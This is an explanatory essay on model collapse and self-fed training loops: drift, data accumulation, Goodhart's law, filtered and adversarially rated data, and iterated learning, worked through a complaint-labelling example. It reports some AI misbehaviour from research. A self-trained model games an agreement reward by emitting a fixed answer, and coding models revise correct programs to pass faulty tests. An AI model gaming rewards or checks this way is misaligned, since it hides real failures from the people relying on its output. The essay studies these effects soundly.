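Suppose burns, cuts and shocks make up half of the safety complaints, and 50 rarer hazards make up the other half, at 1% each. On average, the loop has lost about 7 of the rarer hazards after round 1, 27 after round 5 and 35 after round 10. Every batch still contains 200 safety complaints. The combined share of the rarer hazards also stays at half on average, because the remaining ones become more common as others disappear. The company would notice the losses only if it counted distinct hazards.

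If the loop ran for long enough, only one hazard would remain in the "safety complaint" category, after about $2M = 400$ rounds on average. Each hazard's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. The typical hazards (burns, cuts and shocks) therefore have a 50% chance between them, and each of the 50 rarer hazards has a 1% chance. Different runs would lose different hazards by chance. If the company ran several copies of the loop and they all lost the same hazards, the cause would be something other than neutral drift.

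A real language model has also been trained on other text about swallowed batteries, so it may still mention a hazard that is missing from its latest training set. It may lose detail first. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* illustrates this with a simple model that predicts each word of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction from the previous two, or from a shorter context if that pair wasn't in its training data. As the loop ran, rare word sequences vanished and the model relied more on shorter contexts, which made its text more generic. Similarly, the agent might keep writing complaints that mention batteries and children, but leave out that a child can open the cover.

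### The experiments that made model collapse famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought this problem to wide attention. The researchers distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of a distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and training that does not find the best fit. Only the first is neutral drift, and they consider it the primary cause.

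Their main experiment used OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, and wikitext2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, had it continue every 64-token block of that text (a token is a word or part of one), and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five runs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the rise was minor, although those models also made ten passes over their data instead of five. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

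This experiment doesn't isolate neutral drift, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. The loop therefore favoured likely text from the start. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also wrote some that it would almost never have produced, so they were adding new errors as well as losing rare cases.

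Image models can also fail by copying their training data. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained diffusion models, which create images by removing noise, on the models' own small pictures of animals and vehicles. The early models produced new images, while later ones mostly copied their training images. The overall variance of the data shrinks very slowly in such loops, but the generated images quickly formed tight clusters. The researchers estimated the training set's entropy from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour, and this estimate predicted copying much better than the variance did. A collection of complaints could likewise cover the same broad range of products for a long time while filling up with near-copies.

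### Whether keeping old data prevents collapse

In most early experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that data accumulate in practice, because people don't delete existing internet data after training a model. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. Errors on real test stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones, at every model size and sampling temperature they tried. Training on an equally large set of only generated stories slowed the rise in errors but did not stop it, so the larger training set did not explain the difference.

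The reason is easiest to see for a model that estimates an average. Let $v$ be the sampling variance of one batch's average. With replacement, every round adds $v$. With accumulation, the batch in round $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the pool, so it adds $v/t^2$, and the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times $v$. If round $t$ instead replaces all the data with a generated set $t$ times the original size, it adds $v/t$, and the total still grows without limit.

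| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of $v$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation keeps the error bounded in linear regression, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the argument to a wider class of statistical models. A loop without real data can also keep the error bounded if its batches grow faster than in the third column. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies the required growth rate and finds that it is higher for some models than for the simple Gaussian case.

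Accumulation would make a large difference for the company. If its first 200 complaints were real and it kept them all, the share of a hazard that started at 1% would typically change by about 0.6 percentage points in total, and the hazard could never disappear from the pool.

Critics of this optimistic view say that accumulation only delays collapse. Some of their best evidence comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues themselves, who also trained models to generate faces. Accumulation greatly slowed the damage, but the error kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories. Critics also cite an earlier experiment in which a different type of model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly despite accumulation. The bound in the table applies only to sampling error. If a model leaves out glasses every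 time, it adds the same mistake in every round, and averaging does not remove it.

*Strong Model Collapse* makes the harsher claim that generated data can cause collapse even when they are only 1% of the training set. It treats any data that follow a different rule from the real data as generated. Suppose the two rules differ by a fixed amount $\delta$ and a share $\lambda$ of the training data is generated. With unlimited data, linear regression learns the weighted average of the two rules, which is wrong by $\lambda\delta$, so the squared error stops falling at $\lambda^2\delta^2$. The paper uses "collapse" to mean that more data no longer help. At $\lambda = 1\%$, the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on generated data alone, and at 50% it is a quarter. The result is a serious warning for anyone who relies on ever larger datasets to keep improving a model,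 but it doesn't imply that 1% of generated data ruins a model.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of this dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data, which must rise by any amount, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. A fourth concerns scaling, where extra data help less than expected. The other four describe changes in the model's output: its variance falls towards zero, whole groups of cases vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or cases appear that real data would never contain.

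Schaeffer and colleagues describe two groups that interpreted the same graph differently. The graph showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. The researchers who ran the experiment counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as error growing without limit, so they took the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

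They conclude that catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely for large models trained on the web, because real data remain available and developers keep improving their datasets. They expect models to lose some rare cases but can't say how many or how quickly. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper.) Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, they describe collapse as generally irreversible, and as inevitable for models that train only on generated data. That is compatible with the results on accumulation, where real data stay in the pool.

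Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate that, in a simple model with full replacement, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of training items times the entropy of the original data. Given about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. The formula overstates the time when there are many kinds of case, because on average all items trace back to a single one after about twice as many rounds as there are items, regardless of how varied the data were. The conclusion still holds for the web after this correction. But it gives the company little reassurance, because its loop has only 200 items, and a hazard that makes up 1% of them has about an even chance of vanishing within five rounds.

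### How little real data is enough

The most recent theory asks what happens when real data keep arriving but become an ever smaller part of the total. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition. Let $n_t$ be the size of the batch in round $t$, $\lambda_t$ the expected share of it that the model generated, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool afterwards. The fitted model converges to the truth if and only if

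$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\lambda_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty.$$

Each term is the newly added real data's share of the whole pool. Any fixed positive share of real data per batch is enough. With batches of equal size, $n_t/N_{t+1}$ falls roughly as $1/t$, so a real share that shrinks as $1/\log t$ is still enough. A share that shrinks through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is not, although it would be in a loop that replaced its data and had no sampling error.

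The proof assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, that the first batch is entirely real, that the pool keeps everything, and that the model consists only of the pool's mean and covariance. It does not require distinguishing real data from generated data, which makes it more realistic than earlier results. The estimated mean also converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, but more slowly above half, as in the accumulating pools of the previous section.

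When several models learn from one another, the source of their data matters as well as the amount. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, trace each model's training data through a network of models. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model with no path back to a stable source, such as real data or a model that no longer changes. This happens even if it also learns from a stable source. For example, if the agent learned from staff labels and from a second model trained only on its own outputs, the second model's errors would keep reaching the agent.

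Journalists reported a much stronger claim in 2026. In *The internet is full of AI slop*, Caswell (2026) wrote for Tom's Guide that even tiny amounts of human data may stop AI from degrading itself. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* cited a study in *Physical Review Letters* and reported that a single human-made data point was enough, but noted that collapse had not yet happened in an AI system in active use. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* states that the result concerns exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models. ICTP, the physics institute where one of the researchers works, gives the full reference.

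*Lost in Retraining*, a 2025 preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, proves that a model trained by maximum likelihood only on its own outputs ends up producing very few kinds of output. In several of the paper's examples, one outside data point prevents this, even if the number of generated points is enormous. But that point must be included in every round of retraining, so adding one human example once would not be enough.

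"Prevents collapse" here means that the model keeps moving around instead of getting stuck, which doesn't guarantee that it keeps rare cases. For a hazard with true share $p$ and $m$ outside cases per round, their formula implies that the long-run density of the hazard's share $\mu$ is proportional to

$$\mu^{2mp-1}(1-\mu)^{2m(1-p)-1}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $m = 1$, the hazard's average share is correct, but about 90% of the generated batches of 200 contain no examples of it, and a few contain many. Even with 20 outside cases per round, about half of the batches would contain none.

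### When a loop makes rare cases common

A rare case can also become more common. In *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Han (2026) studies language models that fill in several blanks at once instead of writing one token at a time. The model chooses the tokens in each step independently, so it can combine two that rarely occur together.

Suppose a complaint form has one field for the product and one for the part. Nearly half the forms list "kettle" and "handle", nearly half list "scale" and "battery cover", and the other 1% mix the two up. If the model fills in both fields in the same step, it mixes them up half the time. Any later entry that depends on the mismatch, such as a note that the customer received the wrong part, then becomes common too. Han proves that with $k$ equally likely values per field, the share of mismatches can jump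 in one round from almost nothing to $1 - 1/k$. This happens even with unlimited data and perfect training, so larger batches don't prevent it.

Han also trained two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on their own answers to school mathematics problems for four rounds. When the models filled in blanks in random order, the marker that should end an answer moved from about position 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream, while text continued after it. Filling several blanks at once was only part of the cause, since training errors moved the marker about as far in the first round. Mixing in 50% real data did not stop the marker from moving in LLaDA. When the models used the more common order, keeping their most confident choices first, answers became more alike, and accuracy fell unless Han filtered the answers.

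### Forecasting losses from single rounds

The losses in the table above assume a model that reproduces its training mix without bias. An operator can test this assumption without running the loop for years. Zhang and colleagues ran a few short loops to collect typical outputs, built training sets with different numbers of rare cases, and trained a new model on each for one round. They recorded how often each model produced the rare kind. From these results and the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare cases, they calculated the risk that the typical core of the rare kind would be below half its true share after the sixth round. They did not count a loop as a failure if it fell below that level earlier but had recovered by then.

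In a comparison with full six-round loops, the forecast risk was wrong by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten types of generative model, trained on simple two-dimensional data. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because that model's behaviour kept changing from round to round, which can't be seen from a single round. In a separate test with known outputs, replacing the exact probabilities with a bell-curve approximation raised the average error from 0.49 to 1.85 points.

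The company could train several copies of the agent on sets of 200 complaints that each include two about battery covers, and have every copy write a few thousand more. If about 1% of the new complaints concern battery covers, the table is a reasonable guide. If only 0.5% do, and the share keeps halving each round, the expected share falls to about 0.1% after three rounds. Complaints about the hazard will then probably disappear much sooner than the table shows.

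## Working out what a proxy selects for when its choices are fed back

Neutral drift removes hazards at random, so two copies of the same loop lose different ones. But most operators retrain only on outputs that pass a test or earn a high rating. This selection pushes every copy of the loop in the same direction.

Suppose the company adds such a filter to its complaint agent. For each complaint, the agent writes several candidate labels, each paired with a one-sentence explanation. A scoring model rates how convincing each pair is, and the company trains the next version of the agent on the highest-rated pairs. The company still wants accurate labels, but it is now using convincingness as a proxy for accuracy.

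### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy breaks its relationship with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. A high rating reflects partly a good label and partly luck, so selecting for high ratings also selects for luck. If quality and error are both normally distributed and contribute equally to the spread of ratings, labels rated 4 points above the mean are, on average, only 2 points better than the mean. Every inexact proxy has this problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how much it matters depends on how often very large errors occur. When they are common enough, pushing the proxy further can harm the goal. For example, if the scoring model occasionally gives nonsense an enormous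 rating, most of the highest-rated labels will be nonsense.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Confident wording may go with accuracy in ordinary explanations, because the agent hedges when a complaint is unclear. But the highest ratings may go to explanations that express complete certainty about a two-line complaint that nobody could be certain about.

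In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. Detailed complaints are easier to label correctly and to quote, so accurate explanations tend to contain quotations. If the company tells the agent to quote the customer every time, ratings rise without any gain in accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

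Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The team that sells the kitchen scale might earn a bonus for keeping safety complaints low. If its members help rate the candidates, they can favour explanations that dismiss loose battery covers.

Manheim and Garrabrant mostly analyse a single round of selection, in which everything above a threshold passes. Repeated selection, where each generation comes from the survivors of the last, appears only in a footnote. A self-fed loop works this second way, so even a slight preference compounds.

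### How a small preference compounds

Ferbach and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that version $t$ writes output $x$, and $r(x)$ the score of that output. A rater sees $K$ candidates and picks candidate $x_k$ with probability $e^{r(x_k)} / \sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$. A candidate that scores 0.5 higher than its only rival therefore wins 62% of the time. If the next version reproduces the winners exactly,

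$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(x_j)}}\right].$$

As $K$ grows, the average of $e^{r}$ over the candidates approaches its average over everything the model writes, which leaves

$$p_{t+1}(x) \to p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every output, so only differences in score matter. If one kind of output scores $\Delta$ higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$ each round and $e^{t\Delta}$ over $t$ rounds.

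Suppose 1% of the agent's labels are confident but wrong and score 2.5, while the rest are accurate and score 2.0. With very many candidates, the odds of a confident error after $t$ rounds are $(0.01/0.99)\,e^{0.5t}$. For two or four candidates, the shares in the table come from applying the exact formula round by round.

| Round | Errors, 2 candidates | Errors, 4 candidates | Errors, very many candidates | Average score, very many candidates |
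|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.01 |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 11% | 2.05 |
| 10 | 8% | 26% | 60% | 2.30 |
| 15 | 22% | 69% | 95% | 2.47 |

In the last two columns, the average score rises throughout while accuracy falls from 99% to 5%. Comparing fewer candidates slows this considerably. Always keeping the top scorer, instead of choosing at random in proportion to $e^{r}$, speeds it up. If every confident error outscored every accurate label, by however small a gap, and the company always kept the best of four, errors would reach 92% after four rounds.

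The limiting formula assumes that raters compare very many candidates, that the model trains only on the winners, and that it can fit them exactly. The score must also stay fixed. For any $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove a weaker result. If $r_*$ is the highest score that the first version can reach, the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

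The increase stops only when all outputs have the same score. If the first version gave outputs with the top score a positive probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in their original proportions. So this kind of filter can make a rare output dominant, but it can't introduce one that the first version would never produce.

The formula also connects filtering with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. That method raises a score while applying a penalty of weight $b$ for distance from the starting model, and its ideal solution is proportional to $p_0 e^{r/b}$. Filtering for $t$ rounds gives the same distribution as setting $b = 1/t$. A company that only filters and retrains is therefore optimising its score under a penalty that weakens every round, even if nobody thinks of the process as optimisation.

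Filtering by a score can change the mix of categories even when the score doesn't target any category. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly generated 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles and retrained the model on 2,500 selected using a score. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing aeroplanes. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

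An operator can estimate the effect without knowing how the score works. Suppose safety staff check a sample of candidates from before the filter and a sample of winners from after it, and find confident errors in 2.0% of the candidates and 2.9% of the winners. The odds of a confident error have grown by a factor of 1.46. If they grew by the same factor each round, confident errors would make up half of all labels after about ten rounds. Detecting a difference of this size reliably takes about 4,600 labels in each sample.

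### When fresh labels can hold an error down

Without selection, any fixed share of fresh data eventually removes an error from a loop that replaces its data, provided that sampling error is negligible. With selection, the fresh share has to outweigh the filter. Let staff supply a share $\rho$ of each training set, and assume that they never make confident errors. If $u_t$ is the share of such errors in version $t$, then with very many candidates

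$$u_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,\frac{u_t\,e^{\Delta}}{1+u_t(e^{\Delta}-1)}.$$

While errors are rare, each round multiplies them by about $(1-\rho)e^{\Delta}$, so they die out only if $\rho \ge 1-e^{-\Delta}$. For a gap of 0.5, the threshold is 39%. Below it, setting $u_{t+1} = u_t$ gives the share at which errors settle:

$$u^* = \frac{(1-\rho)e^{\Delta}-1}{e^{\Delta}-1}.$$

When staff supply 30% of the labels, 24% of the agent's labels end up as confident errors. That share rises to 75% when staff supply only 10%. If raters compare only two candidates, the threshold falls to about 20%. The company can therefore gain as much by weakening the filter as by paying for more labels.

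The theorems for mixed data in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* support the same conclusion. They assume that the loop starts from the real distribution and adds the same share of real data every round. The average of $e^{r}$ then stays above its starting value, so the loop no longer settles at the real distribution. The paper also bounds how far the model can move, but the proof covers only filtered shares below $1/K$, or 25% for four candidates. In the experiment with classifier confidence, making two thirds of the training set real kept the classes roughly even, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

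### Raters who want something else

The members of the sales team don't need to be a majority to change the outcome. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the model to a share $\phi$ of raters who follow a different score $\tilde r$. With very many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an output by

$$(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

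Suppose that explanations dismissing battery covers are still rare and that ordinary raters score them 0.5 lower than other explanations. If a fifth of the raters belong to the sales team and score them 0.5 higher, the factor is $0.8e^{-0.5} + 0.2e^{0.5} \approx 0.81$, and the dismissals become rarer. If the sales team scores them 1.0 higher, the factor is about 1.03, and the dismissals spread. So a fifth of the raters can outweigh the rest if their preference is about twice as strong.

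More generally, Wei and Zhang prove that the outcome depends on the covariance between $e^{r}$ and $e^{\tilde r}$. The ordinary raters' score is still guaranteed to increase if the two rise and fall together, but not if they move in opposite directions. In experiments with the same sort of small pictures, they reversed 20% of the preferences between pairs. Reversals chosen to do the most damage led the model to produce mainly the least popular classes. Random reversals did much less harm, although the results varied between runs. This can happen without malice, since raters who all misread the definition in the same way also judge by a common score.

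Wei and Zhang conclude that real data don't defend against hostile raters, because such data pull the model towards the real mix of pictures rather than towards what users prefer. For the complaint agent, however, the company wants the real mix of hazards. Accurate staff labels would therefore help, though perhaps not enough to offset the filter.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some training methods need no raters. The model answers each question several times and is rewarded for every answer that matches the most common one. The hope is that correct answers will agree with one another while mistakes vary.

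In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It answered each training problem 32 times per round. On two of three training sets, its peak accuracy on unseen competition problems essentially matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps at about 75% of the other model's final accuracy.

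Accuracy then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the highest possible reward, because the reward measures how often the model's answers agree. The dashboard in the complaint example hides drift in the same way, because it also measures agreement between outputs that share a source.

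Checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the problems showed when to stop training, and training on only the easiest third delayed the collapse. Taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. Those answers can still be wrong, but they don't change as the model does.

Majority voting can also amplify an error before any training. If the agent wrongly labels a particular battery-cover complaint "other" 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent attempts will choose "other" 75% of the time, and a vote over 65 will do so about 95% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most problems in a hard science test. Two checks that take little compute, used to choose which problems to put to a vote, could not prevent the losses.

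Step-by-step reasoning can make agreement between answers less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

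Yet majority votes often work well in training, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. Each training step adds up the updates from many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore do little damage if they push the model in unrelated directions. If each label is flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected training step is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one. At $\varepsilon = 30\%$, it is 40% as large but has the same direction.

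Wilson and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine between the expected step under each set of labels and the step under correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the two steps point in the same direction and negative when they point in partly opposite directions.

| Source of labels | Share wrong | Cosine with correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
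| Flips by a rule based on answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by a rule based on answer length | 31% | −0.13 |

(A value slightly above 1 is an estimation error.) Whether the errors share a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are.

These results are consistent with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues examined only the first 20 training steps, and their errors already accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. When a model gives every problem the same answer, its errors share the strongest possible pattern. On unseen problems, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-answer majority from 75% to 77%, while training with correct labels raised it to 85%.

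The complaint agent has a worse problem than a mathematics model, whose wrong answers can be any number. A safety complaint has only one wrong label, "other", so mistakes on it always agree. The agent's notes also lead it to make the same mistake on every battery-cover complaint. Newer safeguards don't fully solve this problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

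### Revising correct work to satisfy a faulty test

A model can also drift without retraining, by revising its work until it passes a check. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. The researchers then used correct, hidden tests to measure whether the program still solved the original problem.

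All six models did worse after revising, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025. For most models, the largest drop came at the first revision. They rarely cheated by hard-coding the expected output for a particular input. For most models, 40% to 70% of the faulty revisions changed the program so that it violated the original specification or solved a different problem, which Chen and colleagues call semantic drifting. The models had apparently treated the faulty test as evidence that they had misunderstood the problem. GPT-5 often reversed such a change after seeing a correct test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors more often accumulated.

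Training Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to repair programs using test results raised its count of faulty revisions from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong test results to the training data reduced the count to 85, but 64 of those were still cases of semantic drifting. The retrained model also did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests, which the researchers attribute to greater caution about all feedback.

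The complaint agent could fail in this way within a week. If the checker wrongly rejected the agent's label for a battery cover, the agent might change the definition in its notes to fit the verdict, and every later label would follow the new definition.

### Filters that preserve what a model would lose

Selection can also protect content. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis models agents that predict each word from the previous $n-1$ words, can look $L$ words further ahead, and publish text that later agents learn from. Under a descriptive rule, the agents may deliberate at length, but they publish what fits the existing text. Under a normative rule, they score or reject drafts by a standard, such as whether a test passes or a proof is valid.

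Suppose every record consists of four words. The first is "child" or "adult", equally often. The next two are always "opened cover", and the last is "safety" after "child" and "other" after "adult". A model that predicts each word from only the previous two has the same input, "opened cover", every time it writes the last word, so it writes "safety" and "other" equally often. If it regenerates all the records, the link between the first and last words disappears after one round. If a filter then keeps mismatched records only a tenth as often as matched ones, ten out of eleven published records have the right ending in every round, even though the model still writes the last word without using the first.

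Riis measures such structure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the published text and what a short-context model would write from its own statistics. In this example, the divergence starts at 1 bit. It falls to 0 without the filter and levels off at about 0.56 bits with it.

Riis proves a general version for both rules. Under descriptive publication, the divergence is zero in every stable state, so looking ahead no longer helps. Under normative publication, the divergence stays above zero if the standard requires structure the short-context model can't produce. It can't exceed $L\log_2 s$ bits, where $s$ is the number of distinct words. The normative result covers soft rules, which give poor drafts less weight instead of excluding them. With a hard cut-off, a tiny change in the text can change which draft is selected, and the outcome can shift abruptly.

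In Riis's own calculation, with five words and $L = 2$, the upper limit is 4.64 bits. The descriptive loop fell almost to zero, while the normative loop levelled off at a higher value. The paper gives two values for that plateau, 2.57 bits in the caption and 0.109 in the graph's heading, so the calculation is better evidence that structure survives than of how much survives.

The theorem also holds even if the standard is wrong. If the filter in the example preferred "other" after "child", it would preserve the wrong link just as reliably. The company needs the standard to track the danger to customers, and the mathematics can't guarantee that it does.

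Riis presents word counts as a solvable case and does not claim that modern language models follow the same dynamics. A modern model could easily fit all four words of the record in its context and might never lose the link. The fixed-point results also assume unlimited text. In an illustration with Conan Doyle's fiction, the text became more repetitive because samples were finite and a filter favoured drafts the model could continue for longer. Riis adds that publishing only successful results can remove failed attempts that later learners need. If the company stored only its final labels, for instance, the next version could not learn why staff had disagreed about a battery cover.

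### Independent checks with a narrow view

A check can be accurate and independent of the loop and still cause drift. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals and banks that can't share records and so judge generated data only against their own. Each institution's records are real but cover only part of the population. Qiao et al. prove that if every round keeps the outputs nearest to a local target, the model's average moves to that target and its variance shrinks to zero.

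This happens even if the pool keeps all earlier data, including the original real data. Keeping earlier data protects an unfiltered loop because later sampling errors carry less and less weight. But a biased filter pushes the data in the same direction every round, so its effects add up. The proof assumes normally distributed data and a starting point close enough to the target.

The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds. In one dimension, if the target lies at the centre and each round keeps the nearer half of the outputs, their formula gives a variance proportional to about $t^{-0.86}$, so ten times as many rounds reduce it to about a seventh. The variance falls fastest in the early rounds, so an audit that starts late may find a category that looks stable because it has already narrowed.

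Suppose the company's safety staff built a reference from last year's injury reports, which were all burns, cuts and shocks. Every label could be correct, and the agent would have had no part in choosing them, but a filter that kept only candidates resembling those reports would still remove the battery covers. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, references that combined information from several institutions reduced the loss of diversity. The company could likewise add cases from product recalls and near misses, which include dangers that have not yet hurt any of its customers.

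## Predicting where repeated paraphrase and retrieval lead

A loop can drift in a predictable direction even without a filter. When a model summarises its own summaries, each rewrite adds a little of what the model would have written anyway, and over many rounds these additions can outweigh the original text. The theory of such chains, called iterated learning, comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns them from the one before.

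### What a chain of learners settles on

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain in which each learner hears only what the previous learner produced. All the learners start with the same prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before hearing anything, and they update it by Bayes' rule. The same analysis applies to a model that infers what a category means from cases that an earlier copy labelled.

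Suppose the complaint agent can read "safety complaint" in two ways. On the injury reading, somebody must have been hurt. On the risk reading, a danger is enough. The model's prior gives the injury reading a probability of 0.7 and the risk reading 0.3. In each round, the agent sees one borderline complaint, such as the hot plug, with the label that the previous version gave it. The agent settles on a reading and labels another borderline complaint for the next version. Its label matches its reading 80% of the time, so a version with the injury reading usually writes "other". Bayes' rule gives

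$$P(\text{injury} \mid \text{other}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.90, \qquad P(\text{injury} \mid \text{safety}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37.$$

Suppose the first version holds the risk reading and writes "safety" with probability 0.8 and "other" with probability 0.2. If the next version samples, meaning that it adopts each reading with the probability it now gives it, it adopts the injury reading with probability $0.8 \times 0.37 + 0.2 \times 0.90 \approx 0.48$. This probability rises to 0.63 after two rounds and 0.68 after three, approaching 0.70. Each round reduces the distance from 0.70 to 32% of its previous value.

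The chain therefore converges to the prior wherever it starts. Griffiths and Kalish proved this for any set of languages and any amount of data per round, provided that the chain can get from every language to every other. Better evidence only slows the convergence. Closing nine tenths of the gap to the prior takes about two rounds in the example, nine if the labels are right 95% of the time, and 41 if each version sees ten labels that are each right 80% of the time.

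A single chain keeps switching between readings even after the probability settles. At a probability of 0.70, the agent in the example still switches in about 29% of rounds.

Learners may instead always pick the most likely reading. In the example, this reduces the prior's influence, because one label is enough to outweigh it. Each version therefore follows the label, and the chain ends at 50/50. The prior has more influence when the evidence is weak or ambiguous.

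| What each version sees | Injury reading in the long run, if versions sample | If they pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| One borderline label, right 80% of the time | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The same, but half of the complaints fit both readings | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Two borderline labels, each right 80% of the time | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| One borderline label, right 65% of the time | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In the second row, half of the complaints are like the one about the scalded hand, which is a safety complaint on either reading. Its label doesn't indicate which reading the last version held, so the agent relies on its prior and picks the injury reading every time. In the third row, two conflicting labels cancel out, which has the same effect.

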